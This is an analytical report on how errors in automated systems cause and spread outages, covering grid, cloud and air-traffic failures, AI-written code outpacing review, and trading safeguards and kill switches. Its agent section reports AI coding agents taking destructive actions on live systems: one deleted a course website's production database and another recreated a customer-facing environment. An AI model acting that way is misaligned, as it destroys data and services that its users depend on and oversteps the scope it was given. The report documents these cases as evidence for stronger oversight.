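The software failure was also only one of several causes of the blackout. NERC, the industry body responsible for the grid's reliability standards, objected to explanations like "the alarm processor failed". Its *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) blamed the decisions of people and organisations, such as not cutting back the trees. This is a reasonable judgment about responsibility, and it doesn't contradict the point about detection. If FirstEnergy had trimmed its trees, the alarms could still have failed in the same way, but few people would have heard about it.

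A purely human mistake weakened the next safeguard, a program that the regional organisation overseeing FirstEnergy used to check the condition of the grid every five minutes. Earlier that day, an analyst had switched off the program's automatic schedule to fix a problem, then forgot to switch it back on before going to lunch. Someone discovered this at about 2:40, but the program did not work properly again until 4:04, two minutes before the failures began to spread.

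### Which part of the argument each outage supports

| Outage | Error lay hidden | How it spread | Time to detect | Time from start until the fault stopped | Full recovery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | About 5 months | 8.5 million computers in 78 minutes | Less than 78 minutes | 78 minutes, for new downloads | About 99% of sensors after 10 days |
| Google, 2025 | 14 days | Worldwide in seconds | Within 2 minutes | 40 minutes | Up to 2 hours 40 minutes; longer for some products |
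| AWS, 2025 | Unknown | One region at once, then related services over several hours | Almost none | 2 hours 37 minutes | 14 hours 32 minutes; about 28 hours for some databases |
| UK air traffic control, 2023 | Almost 5 years | Main system and backup in 20 seconds | Almost none | 5 hours 55 minutes | 9.5 hours for traffic limits; days for passengers |
| North American blackout, 2003 | Unknown | Backup server in 13 minutes; wider grid after almost 2 hours | Up to 88 minutes | Not before the blackout | Up to 4 days in parts of the United States |

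Only the blackout strongly supports the claim that errors in automated systems are harder to detect while they do harm. In that case, the fault was hard to detect because it disabled the alarms. Similarly, a bug at Citigroup in 2021 switched off the control that should have reported a million duplicate orders. AWS's intermittent connection errors are a milder example.

The Google and CrowdStrike failures support the claim that fast automation with little human oversight makes errors more damaging, mainly because of the speed. Google's engineers could hardly have responded faster, but the bad policy had reached every region before they started. If the policy had taken an hour to reach each new region, ten minutes would have been enough to confine the crashes to the first one. CrowdStrike's staff would have had far fewer machines to repair if the file had gone to only 1 percent of customers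 in the first 78 minutes.

The AWS and air traffic failures also support only the claim about damage, but speed was less important in them. AWS's error affected the database in one region, but it was damaging because so many other services relied on that database and all tried to recover at the same time. This is close to what Perrow meant by tight coupling, although he was more interested in how failures spread than in how recoveries do. The British air traffic failure did so much damage because people could do less than a tenth of the computers' work.

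An error that stays hidden for five years is certainly hard to detect, but slow systems contain latent errors too, and none of these cases shows that automation kept the error hidden longer. The British system may even have reached its error sooner because it was fast. People working day and night at 60 plans an hour would have needed more than 28 years to process 15 million plans. They would probably also have handled the plan that caused the failure correctly, since a person is unlikely to mistake a point in North Dakota for the place where a flight from Los Angeles to Paris leaves British airspace.

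Outages are also of limited use for studying how errors are detected, because they are cases in which a service has stopped, which is easy to notice. They are fair evidence that crashes are quick to detect, but they provide little evidence about programs that keep running and give wrong answers.

### How common such failures are

We can't tell from five famous failures how often automation causes outages. Ben Treynor Sloss, who founded Google's reliability engineering team, wrote in 2016 that changes to running systems caused roughly 70 percent of outages. This figure is a rule of thumb from one company. It also combines manual and automated changes, so it doesn't measure whether an automated change is riskier than a manual one.

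NATS, which runs about 270 systems, gave a rare account of failures that don't make the news. From January to October 2023, about 91 percent of the engineering events that required fallback procedures were planned, and about 8 percent were technical incidents. Only two events delayed flights: the failure on 28 August and a network fault in June that caused 12,395 minutes of delay. NATS published these figures while defending its record, but they suggest that staff and backup systems usually contain technical faults before passengers notice.

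A count of outages would also have to separate programming errors from other causes. On 20 October 2026, part of Google's London region lost service for about six hours, which Google Cloud (2026) attributed to a disruption of the external power supply. The outage would have looked much like the one in June 2025 to a customer whose website went down.

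## AI agents and AI-written code

If Treynor Sloss was even roughly right that changes cause most outages, the number of changes programmers make matters, and AI tools are increasing it quickly. Some of these tools complete a line of code as the programmer types. Others are AI agents that can write, test and submit an entire change while the programmer does something else.

At many software companies, a change begins as a pull request, a proposed edit to the shared code. Automatic tests run on it, another programmer reviews it, and somebody merges it into the product. If the change causes trouble later, a programmer can revert (undo) it. Like other kinds of human approval, review is slow, so reviewers have trouble keeping up when the volume of code grows.

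*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the amount of code in each change at Meta more than doubled within a year, while the number of changes per developer rose by 51 percent. Together, these figures imply about three times as much code per developer. AI agents accounted for more than 80 percent of the growth in the number of changes. Over the same period, the share of changes that reviewers got to within 24 hours fell.

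AI-written code can also be harder to judge. Beginners' mistakes often come with messy code that puts reviewers on guard, but AI tools tend to write tidy code whether or not it is correct. In *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, Nolan (2026) reported an example from David Loker, an executive at the code-review company CodeRabbit, in which an AI assistant wrote code that looked valid but relied on false assumptions about the company's systems. Loker said the code might have passed a quick review and would have crashed the database.

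### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a medium-sized software company, using records the company provided of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company put no limit on how much its staff could use AI coding tools.

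The average number of pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. AI probably did not cause all of this increase. A study by He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and subtracted the change among other developers whose use of AI stayed the same in those months. Their main estimate was that AI had raised output by about 46 percent at the level of use the company had reached by the end of the period. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them.

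The company's total number of pull requests grew even more, to 3.1 times the earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times. The number of pull requests per reviewer therefore roughly doubled. The company coped mainly by having AI do more of the reviewing. The share of pull requests with an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 percent, while the share with at least one human review fell from 89 to 68 percent. The share on which human reviewers commented also fell, from 39 to 21 percent.

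These percentages understate the change because the total grew so much. For every 100 pull requests the company used to handle, it later handled about 310:

| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A person reviewed it and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

The figures are approximate, but they show that people commented on more pull requests than before, while the number that nobody reviewed grew about ninefold.

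He and colleagues found little evidence that quality had suffered. AI-written pull requests were as likely to be merged as others. The overall merge rate fell from 91 to 85 percent, which they considered essentially flat, and the share of pull requests that reverted earlier work declined slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the same project.

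Even at a steady revert rate, more changes mean more reverts. He and colleagues estimate that AI use raised the number of reverts per developer by about 40 percent, compared with 80 percent for all pull requests. Bug fixes grew fastest, to 2.6 times their earlier number. The researchers could not tell whether developers had more time to repair old faults or the new code needed more repairs.

### What a flat revert rate can hide

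Engineers revert a change only if it causes a problem, somebody notices, and undoing it is the easiest remedy. The revert rate therefore depends both on how often faults occur and on how often people find them. In this invented example, a company doubles its output, and its code gets either worse or better:

| | Before | After, worse code | After, better code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Changes merged | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
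| Faulty changes | 50 | 200 | 50 |
| Share of faulty changes that someone finds and reverts | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| Reverts | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Revert rate | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Faulty changes left in the product | 30 | 160 | 10 |

The revert rate is 2 percent in all three columns, although the number of faults left in the product ranges from 10 to 160.

A flat revert rate is fairly good evidence that obvious breakages have not become more common, because people notice nearly all changes that crash the product. But it is very weak evidence about changes that quietly produce wrong results. Companies find those partly through review, and reviewers at this company were looking at a smaller share of the code.

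The measure also doesn't show whether a person or an AI tool wrote the code that somebody later undid. He and colleagues warned that their measures cover only a short period and miss defects, incidents and hard-to-maintain code. They concluded only that quality had not dropped suddenly.

An average can also hide rare disasters. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) describes a large technology company whose engineers submit tens of thousands of changes a day, a small fraction of which cause severe incidents. Suppose a company merges 10,000 changes a day and one in 100,000 causes a severe outage, so it has an outage every ten days. If the risk doubles, it has one every five days, and its customers will notice. But even if engineers revert every change that causes an outage, the share of changes reverted rises by only 0.001 percentage points.

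### Reviewers at other organisations

Reviewers are under growing strain at more than one company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers software projects at 224 organisations, including 179 prominent AI developers. People reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests with no trace of AI, a share that held steady. The review rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of AI.

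Review comments per thousand lines of code fell much further. By June 2026 the rate was 36 percent of its early-2024 level for pull requests with traces of AI and 46 percent for those without. Reviewers therefore seem to be reading all code less closely, although some of the pull requests without traces probably also contained AI-written code.

Studies disagree about whether reviewers neglect AI-written code in particular. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, most pull requests that people wrote with AI were closed without explicit review. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of the five agents it examined received more comments on average than human ones, even though projects merged the work of all five faster. At the company that doubled its output, AI-written pull requests drew about 9 percent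 more human comments than similar ones and took about 20 percent longer to merge after the first human review.

These findings can all be true, because a few pull requests with long discussions can raise the average while most get no attention. The evidence that code is outgrowing the time people have to read it is more consistent than the evidence that people are careless with AI-written code.

### Whether AI-written code has more faults

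The largest study is fairly favourable to AI. *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3.52 million code changes made between April 2025 and April 2026 at a large technology company, evidently the researchers' employer, Google. The company's tools recorded which code came from AI as programmers wrote it, so the researchers did not have to guess afterwards. AI's share of the code rose from 29 to 69 percent during the year.

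For code in the language C++, AI-written changes failed about 1.3 times as often as human-written ones when the company's systems tried to build them into a working program. Tools that look for problems such as memory errors also flagged them about 1.3 times as often, but engineers reverted them about 0.9 times as often. Tran and colleagues concluded that automatic checks and human reviewers were catching the fatal errors before or during release. This is plausible, but it took more work from reviewers, who raised almost twice as many objections that the author had to resolve before submitting the change as they did for human-written code.

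The AI-written changes were also larger, with a median of 89 lines compared with 33, so a higher failure rate per change doesn't imply more faults per line. Automatic scans of the submitted code produced slightly fewer warnings about correctness and safety for the AI-written lines. But programmers may give AI different tasks from the ones they do themselves, and the study can't rule out that this explains some of the differences.

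The clearest lasting cost was greater use of computing resources, which a revert rate would not show. Over the year, processor use grew about 5 percent more for functions written mostly by AI than for human-written ones, and memory use grew about 8 percent more. Code like this gives the right answers, so nobody has an urgent reason to revert it, and the company pays slightly more every time it runs.

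An experiment can isolate the effect of AI better than company records can. *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026) describes one with 151 professional developers. Some wrote code with AI and others without it, and different developers then extended that code. The experimenters found no significant difference in how easy the code was to maintain. This is a point in AI's favour, though code that is easy to maintain can still contain errors.

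Other results are less favourable. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) examined AI-written code in public projects. According to *When Review Alone No Longer Scales*, it covered 302,600 commits (saved sets of changes) and found that quality problems introduced by AI persisted and accumulated. CodeRabbit analysed 470 open-source pull requests and found about 1.7 times as many issues in AI-written code as in human-written code. The security company Apiiro found that developers who used AI introduced roughly ten times as many security issues as those who did not.

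Both companies whose figures Nolan reported sell tools for finding such problems. As she described it, Apiiro compared developers rather than equal amounts of code, so part of the difference could reflect developers writing more code.

The fault rate per change may therefore have risen or fallen slightly, depending on the company and the type of fault. But a company that merges twice as many changes has to halve its fault rate to keep the number of faults the same, and none of these studies found an improvement that large.

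### Much more code, a little more software

Code can't harm users until somebody releases it. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. Together, the tools raised commits by 180 percent, the number of projects a developer worked on by 50 percent, and releases by only 30 percent.

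Demirer and colleagues attributed the gap to the work people still do between writing code and releasing it, such as reviewing pull requests. They also found more new apps in three of the four app marketplaces they examined, but no increase in the total use of new apps. Many of the extra apps had few or no users, so any errors in them would do little damage.

The figures are less reassuring about software that people do use. If commits rise to 2.8 times their earlier number and releases to 1.3 times, the average release contains more than twice as many commits. When a release goes wrong, engineers then have more possible causes to check, so they could take longer to stop the harm. Demirer and colleagues did not test this. They could judge quality only indirectly, through ratings and downloads, and their data excluded internal software at companies such as banks.

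In MIT Sloan's article about the study, the researchers concluded that the benefit of AI tools depends on whether they relieve bottlenecks later in the process. Relieving those bottlenecks makes sense for a company that wants to release more software, but review is one of them, and a company that removes it also loses a check on its code.

### Agents with an engineer's permissions

An AI agent can also change live systems directly, often with all the permissions of the engineer who started it. Alexey Grigorev, who runs online courses, used Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code to update a website. Nolan reported that a small setup mistake on his new laptop meant the agent could not distinguish the live site from duplicates that were safe to delete. The agent deleted the live site, including a database with years of course data. Grigorev noticed as it happened, but too late to prevent the loss.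 He eventually recovered the data with help from AWS.

Claude Code has settings that make it ask before it acts, but some programmers let it work alone to save time. Grigorev wrote that he had relied on it too much and had removed safety checks that should have prevented the deletion. The original fault was a human configuration mistake, but a person typing the commands might have recognised the live database before deleting it.

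A similar case at Amazon is disputed. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a Financial Times report that cited four people familiar with the matter. According to the report, AWS engineers let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes to a system in mid-December 2025, and Kiro deleted and recreated the system's environment, causing a 13-hour interruption. The report also said that the agent had the same permissions as its operator and that the engineers had not needed a second person's approval, which is normally required.

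Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it. It argued that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro requests authorisation by default.

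The newspaper described a second incident, involving another of Amazon's AI tools. Amazon said the claim that a second event had affected AWS was "entirely false", and a spokesperson told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in the company.

Both accounts of the December incident are consistent with the main point, that an agent had more power over a live system than it should have had. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same permissions could have deleted the environment, but an engineer making a small repair would probably be less likely than an agent to choose to do so.

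Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. To settle the question, it would have to publish how often Kiro and its engineers each make mistakes like this per change. After the incident, Amazon added human oversight by making peer review mandatory for access to live systems. The damage was tiny compared with the AWS outage of October 2025, and neither side said how long the staff took to notice the error.

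An agent's errors can also go unnoticed for much longer. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed misconfigured evaluations of its models that dated back to April, so detection may have taken about three months.

### Amazon's retail outages

In March 2026 Amazon's shopping website had four serious incidents in one week, according to the Financial Times. In one, shoppers could not check out or see prices for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) gives both sides of the argument that followed. The Financial Times reported that an internal document originally named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back months, but that somebody deleted the phrase before the meeting where the document was to be used. According to CNBC, Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, wrote that the company had not fully established safeguards for using generative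 AI. He promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop.

Amazon replied that only one of the incidents had involved AI tools and that none had involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company said the underlying cause was that its systems had let one team's mistake spread too far, which was unrelated to AI. It also denied reports, such as Tom's Hardware's *Amazon calls engineers to address issues caused by use of AI tools*, that senior engineers now had to approve AI-assisted changes, and said it had introduced no new approval requirements for engineers working with AI.

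This disagreement may be partly about words. If an engineer asks an AI tool what to do and then types the commands himself, the change is AI-assisted but involves no AI-written code. So the deleted phrase could have been accurate for at least one incident, even if everything in Amazon's reply is true. The public record doesn't show whether the phrase was deleted to correct an exaggeration or to avoid embarrassment.

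Even by Amazon's account, the incident is a good example of plausible but wrong output. The tool based its advice on an outdated wiki, and the engineer followed it, much as Skitka's students followed their aid's wrong instructions. But Amazon did not identify the incident, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the week's disruption the bad advice caused.

### AI that catches errors early

AI can also find faults before they do harm. At Meta, a system called RADAR reviews code changes automatically and can approve some without human review. Most AI-written changes must pass fixed safety rules, get a low score from a model that predicts which changes will cause incidents, and pass a language model's review of the code. A change that fails any step goes to a human reviewer. RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000.

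Engineers reverted these changes a third as often as other changes, and the changes caused production incidents one-fiftieth as often. Meta chose the safest changes for RADAR and left the risky ones to people, so the comparison doesn't show whether AI or human reviewers are better. Adams and colleagues acknowledged that their figures don't establish cause. A fairer test would randomly assign eligible changes to human or automatic review.

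The model that predicts risk is more useful evidence that AI can help people find errors. Adams and colleagues gave the example of a model that flags 10 percent of changes and catches 60 percent of those that cause incidents. A reviewer who read only the flagged changes would see six times as many incident-causing changes as one who read the same number at random. The other 40 percent of incident-causing changes would get through unless another check stopped them.

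Coding agents can also correct their own mistakes. *Between the Commits* (2026) examined the complete record of a project in which AI wrote all the code. In 15 of 105 cases, the agent introduced an error and corrected it before saving the change to the project's history. Studies that start from the saved history therefore undercount both the errors AI makes and the errors it corrects. There is no comparable figure for people, who also fix many errors before anyone else sees their code.

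Only four of the 15 errors were in the program itself. Eight were in the tests, and in the other three the agent had failed to update the tests after a correct change. Tests written by the same AI as the code are therefore an imperfect safeguard. If the AI misunderstands what the program should do, it may make the same mistake in both, and the tests will pass. The Citigroup bug similarly disabled the alarm for it.

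*Debt Behind the AI Boom* describes a case in which GitHub's AI assistant, Copilot, introduced a weakness into a public project that could have let an attacker run commands on other people's computers. A programmer later removed the weakness with Copilot's help. The case shows that AI can help to repair security flaws, but one example can't show whether it finds them sooner than people do. He et al. noted that researchers were only beginning to evaluate the automated reviewers that companies already rely on.

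### Banks, exchanges and utilities

The confirmed incidents described here involved a course website, a service for tracking cloud spending and an online shop. None happened at a bank, an exchange or a utility, so they are only indirect evidence of what an agent's error would do in a payment system or a power grid. Banks, exchanges and utilities may also have given agents fewer chances to make serious mistakes, since few firms in the Bank of England's 2026 survey let agents execute trades or initiate payments.

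This could give false comfort, because an agent can cause a trading loss without permission to trade. Knight's disaster began when a technician missed one server while installing new software. A firm that forbids its agents to trade may still let them write, test or install its trading software.

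## Safeguards and the evidence that they work

A firm needs protection against a bad installation of its trading software whether an AI agent or a technician installs it. In terms of the damage formula, a safeguard can make errors rarer, lead to earlier detection, reduce the harm per minute or shorten the time it takes to stop it.

Two sets of trading rules require many of these safeguards. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) introduced Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, which has applied to American brokers since 2011. The EU's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which regulators call RTS 6, has applied to firms that trade with algorithms since January 2018, and Britain kept its own copy after leaving the EU.

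### Testing and second reviews

RTS 6 requires firms to test trading programs away from their live systems and to have a person chosen by senior management authorise each release. Once a year, firms must also check that their systems can handle twice the highest number of messages and trades from the previous six months.

*Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (2014) provides some of the best evidence that more testing would help. Yuan and colleagues examined 198 failures in five widely used systems for storing and processing data. In 92 percent of the catastrophic failures, the software had detected a smaller error and then handled it wrongly. Simple tests of the error-handling code could have exposed the fault in 58 percent of the catastrophic failures. That judgment was made in hindsight, but the researchers also wrote a program to look for such mistakes, and it found 143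 faults and bad practices that developers then confirmed or fixed.

A test covers only the situations that somebody thought to include. CrowdStrike's 12 automated tests all had a wildcard in the position that later caused the crash. Programs also change after testing. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's national market regulators, warns in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) that a series of small adjustments can add up to a large, untested change. For example, 20 adjustments that each make a program's typical order 5 percent larger would increase it to 2.65 times its original size.

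A second reviewer is inexpensive and would probably have saved Knight, but there is little evidence on how many errors second reviews catch in general. The pairs in Skitka's experiment missed as many events as people working alone. A second reviewer may do better if she has to inspect all eight servers herself without first seeing a colleague's note that everything is fine.

### Noticing an error sooner

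A firm can compare the orders leaving its order router with the orders that went in. If a customer ordered 5,000 shares and the router has bought 5,001, the check can halt the router even if no one knows what went wrong.

The check needs its own count of the shares. Knight's router kept buying because it no longer received the count of filled orders, so a check that relied on the same count would have missed the problem. Comparing outputs with inputs also can't catch a mistake in the input. Citigroup's router could have passed such a check in 2022, because it was carrying out the trader's mistaken sell order. ESMA therefore expects firms to apply size and value limits to both the parent order and its child orders.

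RTS 6 also requires alerts within five seconds of an unusual event, and both the trader and an independent risk team must monitor trading in real time. Even in five seconds, Knight's unwanted position would have grown by about $12 million at its average pace. Such an alert can prevent a disaster that develops over 45 minutes, but not one that develops in ten seconds.

Alerts can also fail silently, as FirstEnergy's did in Ohio in 2003. A firm could guard against this by sending a harmless test event through the system every minute and confirming that an alarm appears on the operators' screens.

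### Limits on orders, releases and automatic repairs

Under RTS 6, a firm must automatically block orders whose price, value or size is outside set limits, and must cap the number of messages it sends. But no sensible limit on the size of a single order would have blocked Knight's trades, which averaged about 100 shares each (about 397 million shares in roughly 4 million trades, according to the SEC).

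A firm therefore also needs limits on totals. RTS 6 requires the system to disable a program after it has carried out the same strategy a set number of times, and to keep it disabled until a designated employee turns it back on. This limit would have suited Knight's error well.

ESMA distinguishes hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, from soft blocks, which warn the trader at a lower threshold. It considers hard blocks compulsory and strongly recommends soft ones. It also recommends requiring traders to do something active to dismiss a soft block, such as retyping the order's details. This might have helped at Citigroup, where one click dismissed hundreds of warnings. But if soft blocks appear all day, traders will probably learn to retype orders without thinking.

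A limit also costs money when it stops a program that is working correctly. In an invented example, a limit does this 30 times a year, and each false stop costs the firm $20,000 in lost business. The limit also prevents a $10 million loss once every 20 years on average. The false stops cost $600,000 a year and the protection is worth an average of $500,000 a year, so the firm would be better off without the limit. Doubling the limit might reduce the false stops to five a year and still prevent $9.5 million of the rare loss. The limit would then cost $100,000 a year and save an average of $475,000.

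Loosening a limit can therefore be sensible, and if a firm never does so, its staff may switch the limit off. But the calculation leaves out harm to other investors, and it ignores that a $10 million loss is much worse for a firm that has only $8 million. Regulators therefore have a reason to require tighter limits than firms would choose.

A staged rollout works best against severe, immediate faults like the one in CrowdStrike's data file. The company later promised to release such files in stages. But a small trial can miss a rare fault. If a fault crashed one machine in 10,000 each day, a one-day trial on 100 machines would have only a 1 percent chance of revealing it, while a full release to a million machines would cause about 100 crashes a day.

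Staging also doesn't help if nothing triggers the new code during the rollout, as happened at Google, and it delays urgent updates. A security company that takes a day to release a description of a new attack leaves most of its customers exposed for that day.

Automatic repairs need limits too. During the AWS outage of October 2025, automatic tests took healthy machines out of service, and the company promised to cap how much capacity its load balancers can remove. Suppose a service has 100 machines and needs 70, and a faulty test wrongly marks 40 as broken. Without a cap, the service is immediately ten machines short. If the system can remove only ten machines every ten minutes, engineers have half an hour before the service runs short. But if the 40 machines really are broken, the cap delays their removal, and customers whose requests reach them get errors.

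### Kill switches

RTS 6 requires firms to be able to immediately cancel all their unexecuted orders on every exchange. ESMA has added that a single decision must be enough to do this, and that the procedure should limit the risk of disrupting the market.

Cancelling orders doesn't undo completed trades, and a faulty program can send new orders a millisecond later. Firms must therefore also be able to shut down the program itself. RTS 6 covers this in its rules on emergency planning.

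Stopping a program can be expensive even when the switch works. Suppose a program buys $50 million of shares and normally sells futures straight afterwards to protect the firm against a fall in the market. If someone halts it between the two steps and the market falls 2 percent, the firm loses $1 million. This risk is a good reason to plan in advance what happens to open positions after a stop, as RTS 6 requires, but not to let a program that might be faulty keep running.

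The switch should also work independently of the system it stops, since one fault could otherwise disable both. Google's off switch for its new quota check worked in June 2025, but the crashes had already reached every region.

All of this assumes that somebody decides to use the switch, and even at Tyler Capital that decision took almost half an hour. A firm could write down conditions that require a stop, such as being unable to see its own orders for two minutes, so that nobody has to argue for stopping during an emergency.

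### The rule that Knight broke

Rule 15c3-5 was already in force when Knight failed. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), a broker's controls must be reasonably designed to reject orders that would exceed preset financial limits, including a total limit for the whole firm. They must also reject orders that have an abnormal price or size or appear to be duplicates. The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

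Knight carried out an assessment, but the SEC found that Knight had mostly listed existing controls and checked that they functioned as intended, and had given too little attention to what would happen if the order router malfunctioned. The chief executive's certification for 2012 also did not state that the controls complied with Rule 15c3-5. The case was the first that the SEC brought under that rule.

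Knight's failure shows that a large firm can remain unprotected for a year after a well-written rule takes effect. The rule may still have worked at other brokers, which may have installed controls to comply with it and so avoided losses. Comparing brokers' errors before and after 2011 would help show whether it did, but this would require records of small errors, which firms rarely publish.

More recent European evidence is similar. After a mistaken sale by Citigroup set off the flash crash of May 2022, ESMA and national regulators examined how firms used pre-trade controls. They found that most firms had built the controls into their trading, but their practices were "often divergent and not always robust". Rules seem to be better at getting firms to install controls than at getting them to set the controls well.

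### What the EU's AI law covers

The EU's AI Act contains a more general requirement for human oversight. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the company that supplies a high-risk AI system must design it so that the people assigned to oversee it can:

- understand its abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or reverse its output
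- interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state

There is no record yet of how well Article 14 works, because the obligations for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the obligations now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules.

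It also covers less of finance and infrastructure than one might expect. ESMA notes that AI used for algorithmic trading is not currently high-risk under the Act. For other uses, the Commission gave examples in *Critical Infrastructure* and *Essential Services*, which accompany the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The draft could still change:

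| What the AI does | High-risk? |
| --- | --- |
| Scores a person's creditworthiness for a consumer loan or mortgage | Yes |
| Assesses risks or sets prices for life or health insurance | Yes |
| Decides whether to lend a customer money against their existing securities | No |
| Trades shares | No |
| Adjusts traffic lights to the traffic | Yes |
| Finds anomalies in power grid data to support decisions about shutdowns or grid stability | Yes |
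| Warns a grid control centre of a possible outage, as one of several precautions | No |
| Controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre | Yes |
| Predicts the load on a network | No |

The example of the outage warning is questionable. The danger in Ohio came from warnings that never appeared, because the operators had learned to depend on them. The Commission is right that a false warning would not create an outage, but if a control centre came to rely on such an AI system, a missing warning could do the same kind of harm.

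The Act generally does not cover programs that only follow rules written by people. It probably would not have applied to Knight's router, the British flight-planning software or the alarm program in Ohio, even if it had been in force at the time.

Even where Article 14 applies, some of its requirements may help less than its drafters hope. The Act mentions automation bias by name, which laws seldom do. *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, by Laux and Ruschemeier, examines how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for that bias between the companies that supply AI and those that use it. Suppliers must make awareness of the bias possible, but explaining it to Skitka's students did not reduce the number of unannounced events they missed. Some services also have no safe state for a stop button to put them in, as the British air traffic failure showed.

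### Trading halts

A firm's limits apply only to its own orders, but an exchange can pause trading for everyone. The five-second pause in the futures market in May 2010 is an encouraging example, though evidence from later halts is more mixed.

American exchanges have used a system called Limit Up-Limit Down since 2013, replacing simpler trading pauses from 2010. For most large companies, it blocks trades more than 5 percent above or below the average price of the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for five minutes. Because of these limits, nobody can sell a $40 share for a penny during normal trading hours, as people did in 2010.

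In *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?* (2019), Hautsch and Horvath used Nasdaq order data to study the pauses introduced after May 2010. The pauses tended to interrupt price trends and helped traders find a new price, but they made prices more volatile and widened the gap between buying and selling prices. This tradeoff is reasonable if the pause stops an error, but bad if the price was already right.

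On 24 August 2015, American shares plunged at the opening, and SEC staff counted 1,278 trading halts in 471 securities. Most of these securities were exchange-traded funds, which own a collection of shares and trade like a share themselves. When a fund is cheaper than the shares it owns, traders normally buy it, which pushes its price back up. But when some of those shares have stopped trading, traders can't tell what the fund is worth or protect themselves by selling the shares. The halts therefore discouraged the people who could have corrected the prices, and some stopped trading while prices were recovering.

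This was a serious flaw, and the exchanges later changed how trading resumes after a halt. But some investors might have sold at even worse prices without halts, so the flaw doesn't show that removing them would have helped the market.

China had a worse experience with circuit breakers. In January 2016 it introduced one that paused all share trading for 15 minutes when the main index fell 5 percent and closed the market for the day when it fell 7 percent. The market hit both limits on the first trading day of the year, 4 January. On 7 January it closed within half an hour of opening. After the pause that day, the index's loss grew from 5 to 7 percent in only a couple of minutes. The regulator suspended the system that evening.

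Many people blamed the magnet effect, in which traders rush to sell before a halt because they fear being unable to sell later. Their selling pushes the price towards the limit and makes a halt more likely. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), by Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, shows mathematically how this can happen even if all traders are rational. The short gap between China's two limits probably made the effect stronger. But the circuit breaker can't explain the whole fall, since the index lost about a fifth of its value in January and most of the month's trading took place after its suspension.

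Evidence from other markets is divided. Cho, Russell and colleagues (2003) found that Taiwanese share prices accelerated as they approached the upper daily limit, but only weak evidence of this at the lower limit, where panic should matter most. Falls in American share prices triggered market-wide halts on four days in March 2020, and a working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm. Its members had helped design the system, so they were not neutral. Still, the 7 percent limit that triggered those halts was 6 percentage points from the next, whereas China's limits were only 2 points apart.

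Halts based on prices also miss programming errors that hardly move the price. American single-stock limits don't apply after the market closes, when many companies publish their results. In early 2024 the ride-hailing company Lyft published results with a typo that gave a forecast increase in profitability as 500 basis points (5 percentage points) instead of 50. *Selling Spirals* (Frazier, 2024) describes how trading algorithms bought shares and pushed the price up 60 percent before people noticed the mistake.

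### Slowing down the market

An exchange could slow the market slightly all the time instead of stopping it in emergencies. Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed such a slowdown in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015). Exchanges normally process orders one at a time as they arrive, so a trader who is a microsecond faster than rivals gets the trade. The economists studied brief gaps between the prices of the E-mini and a fund that tracks the same index. A typical gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and seven by 2011. The profit on each gap had hardly changed, so firms were spending heavily to earn about the same profit slightly sooner.

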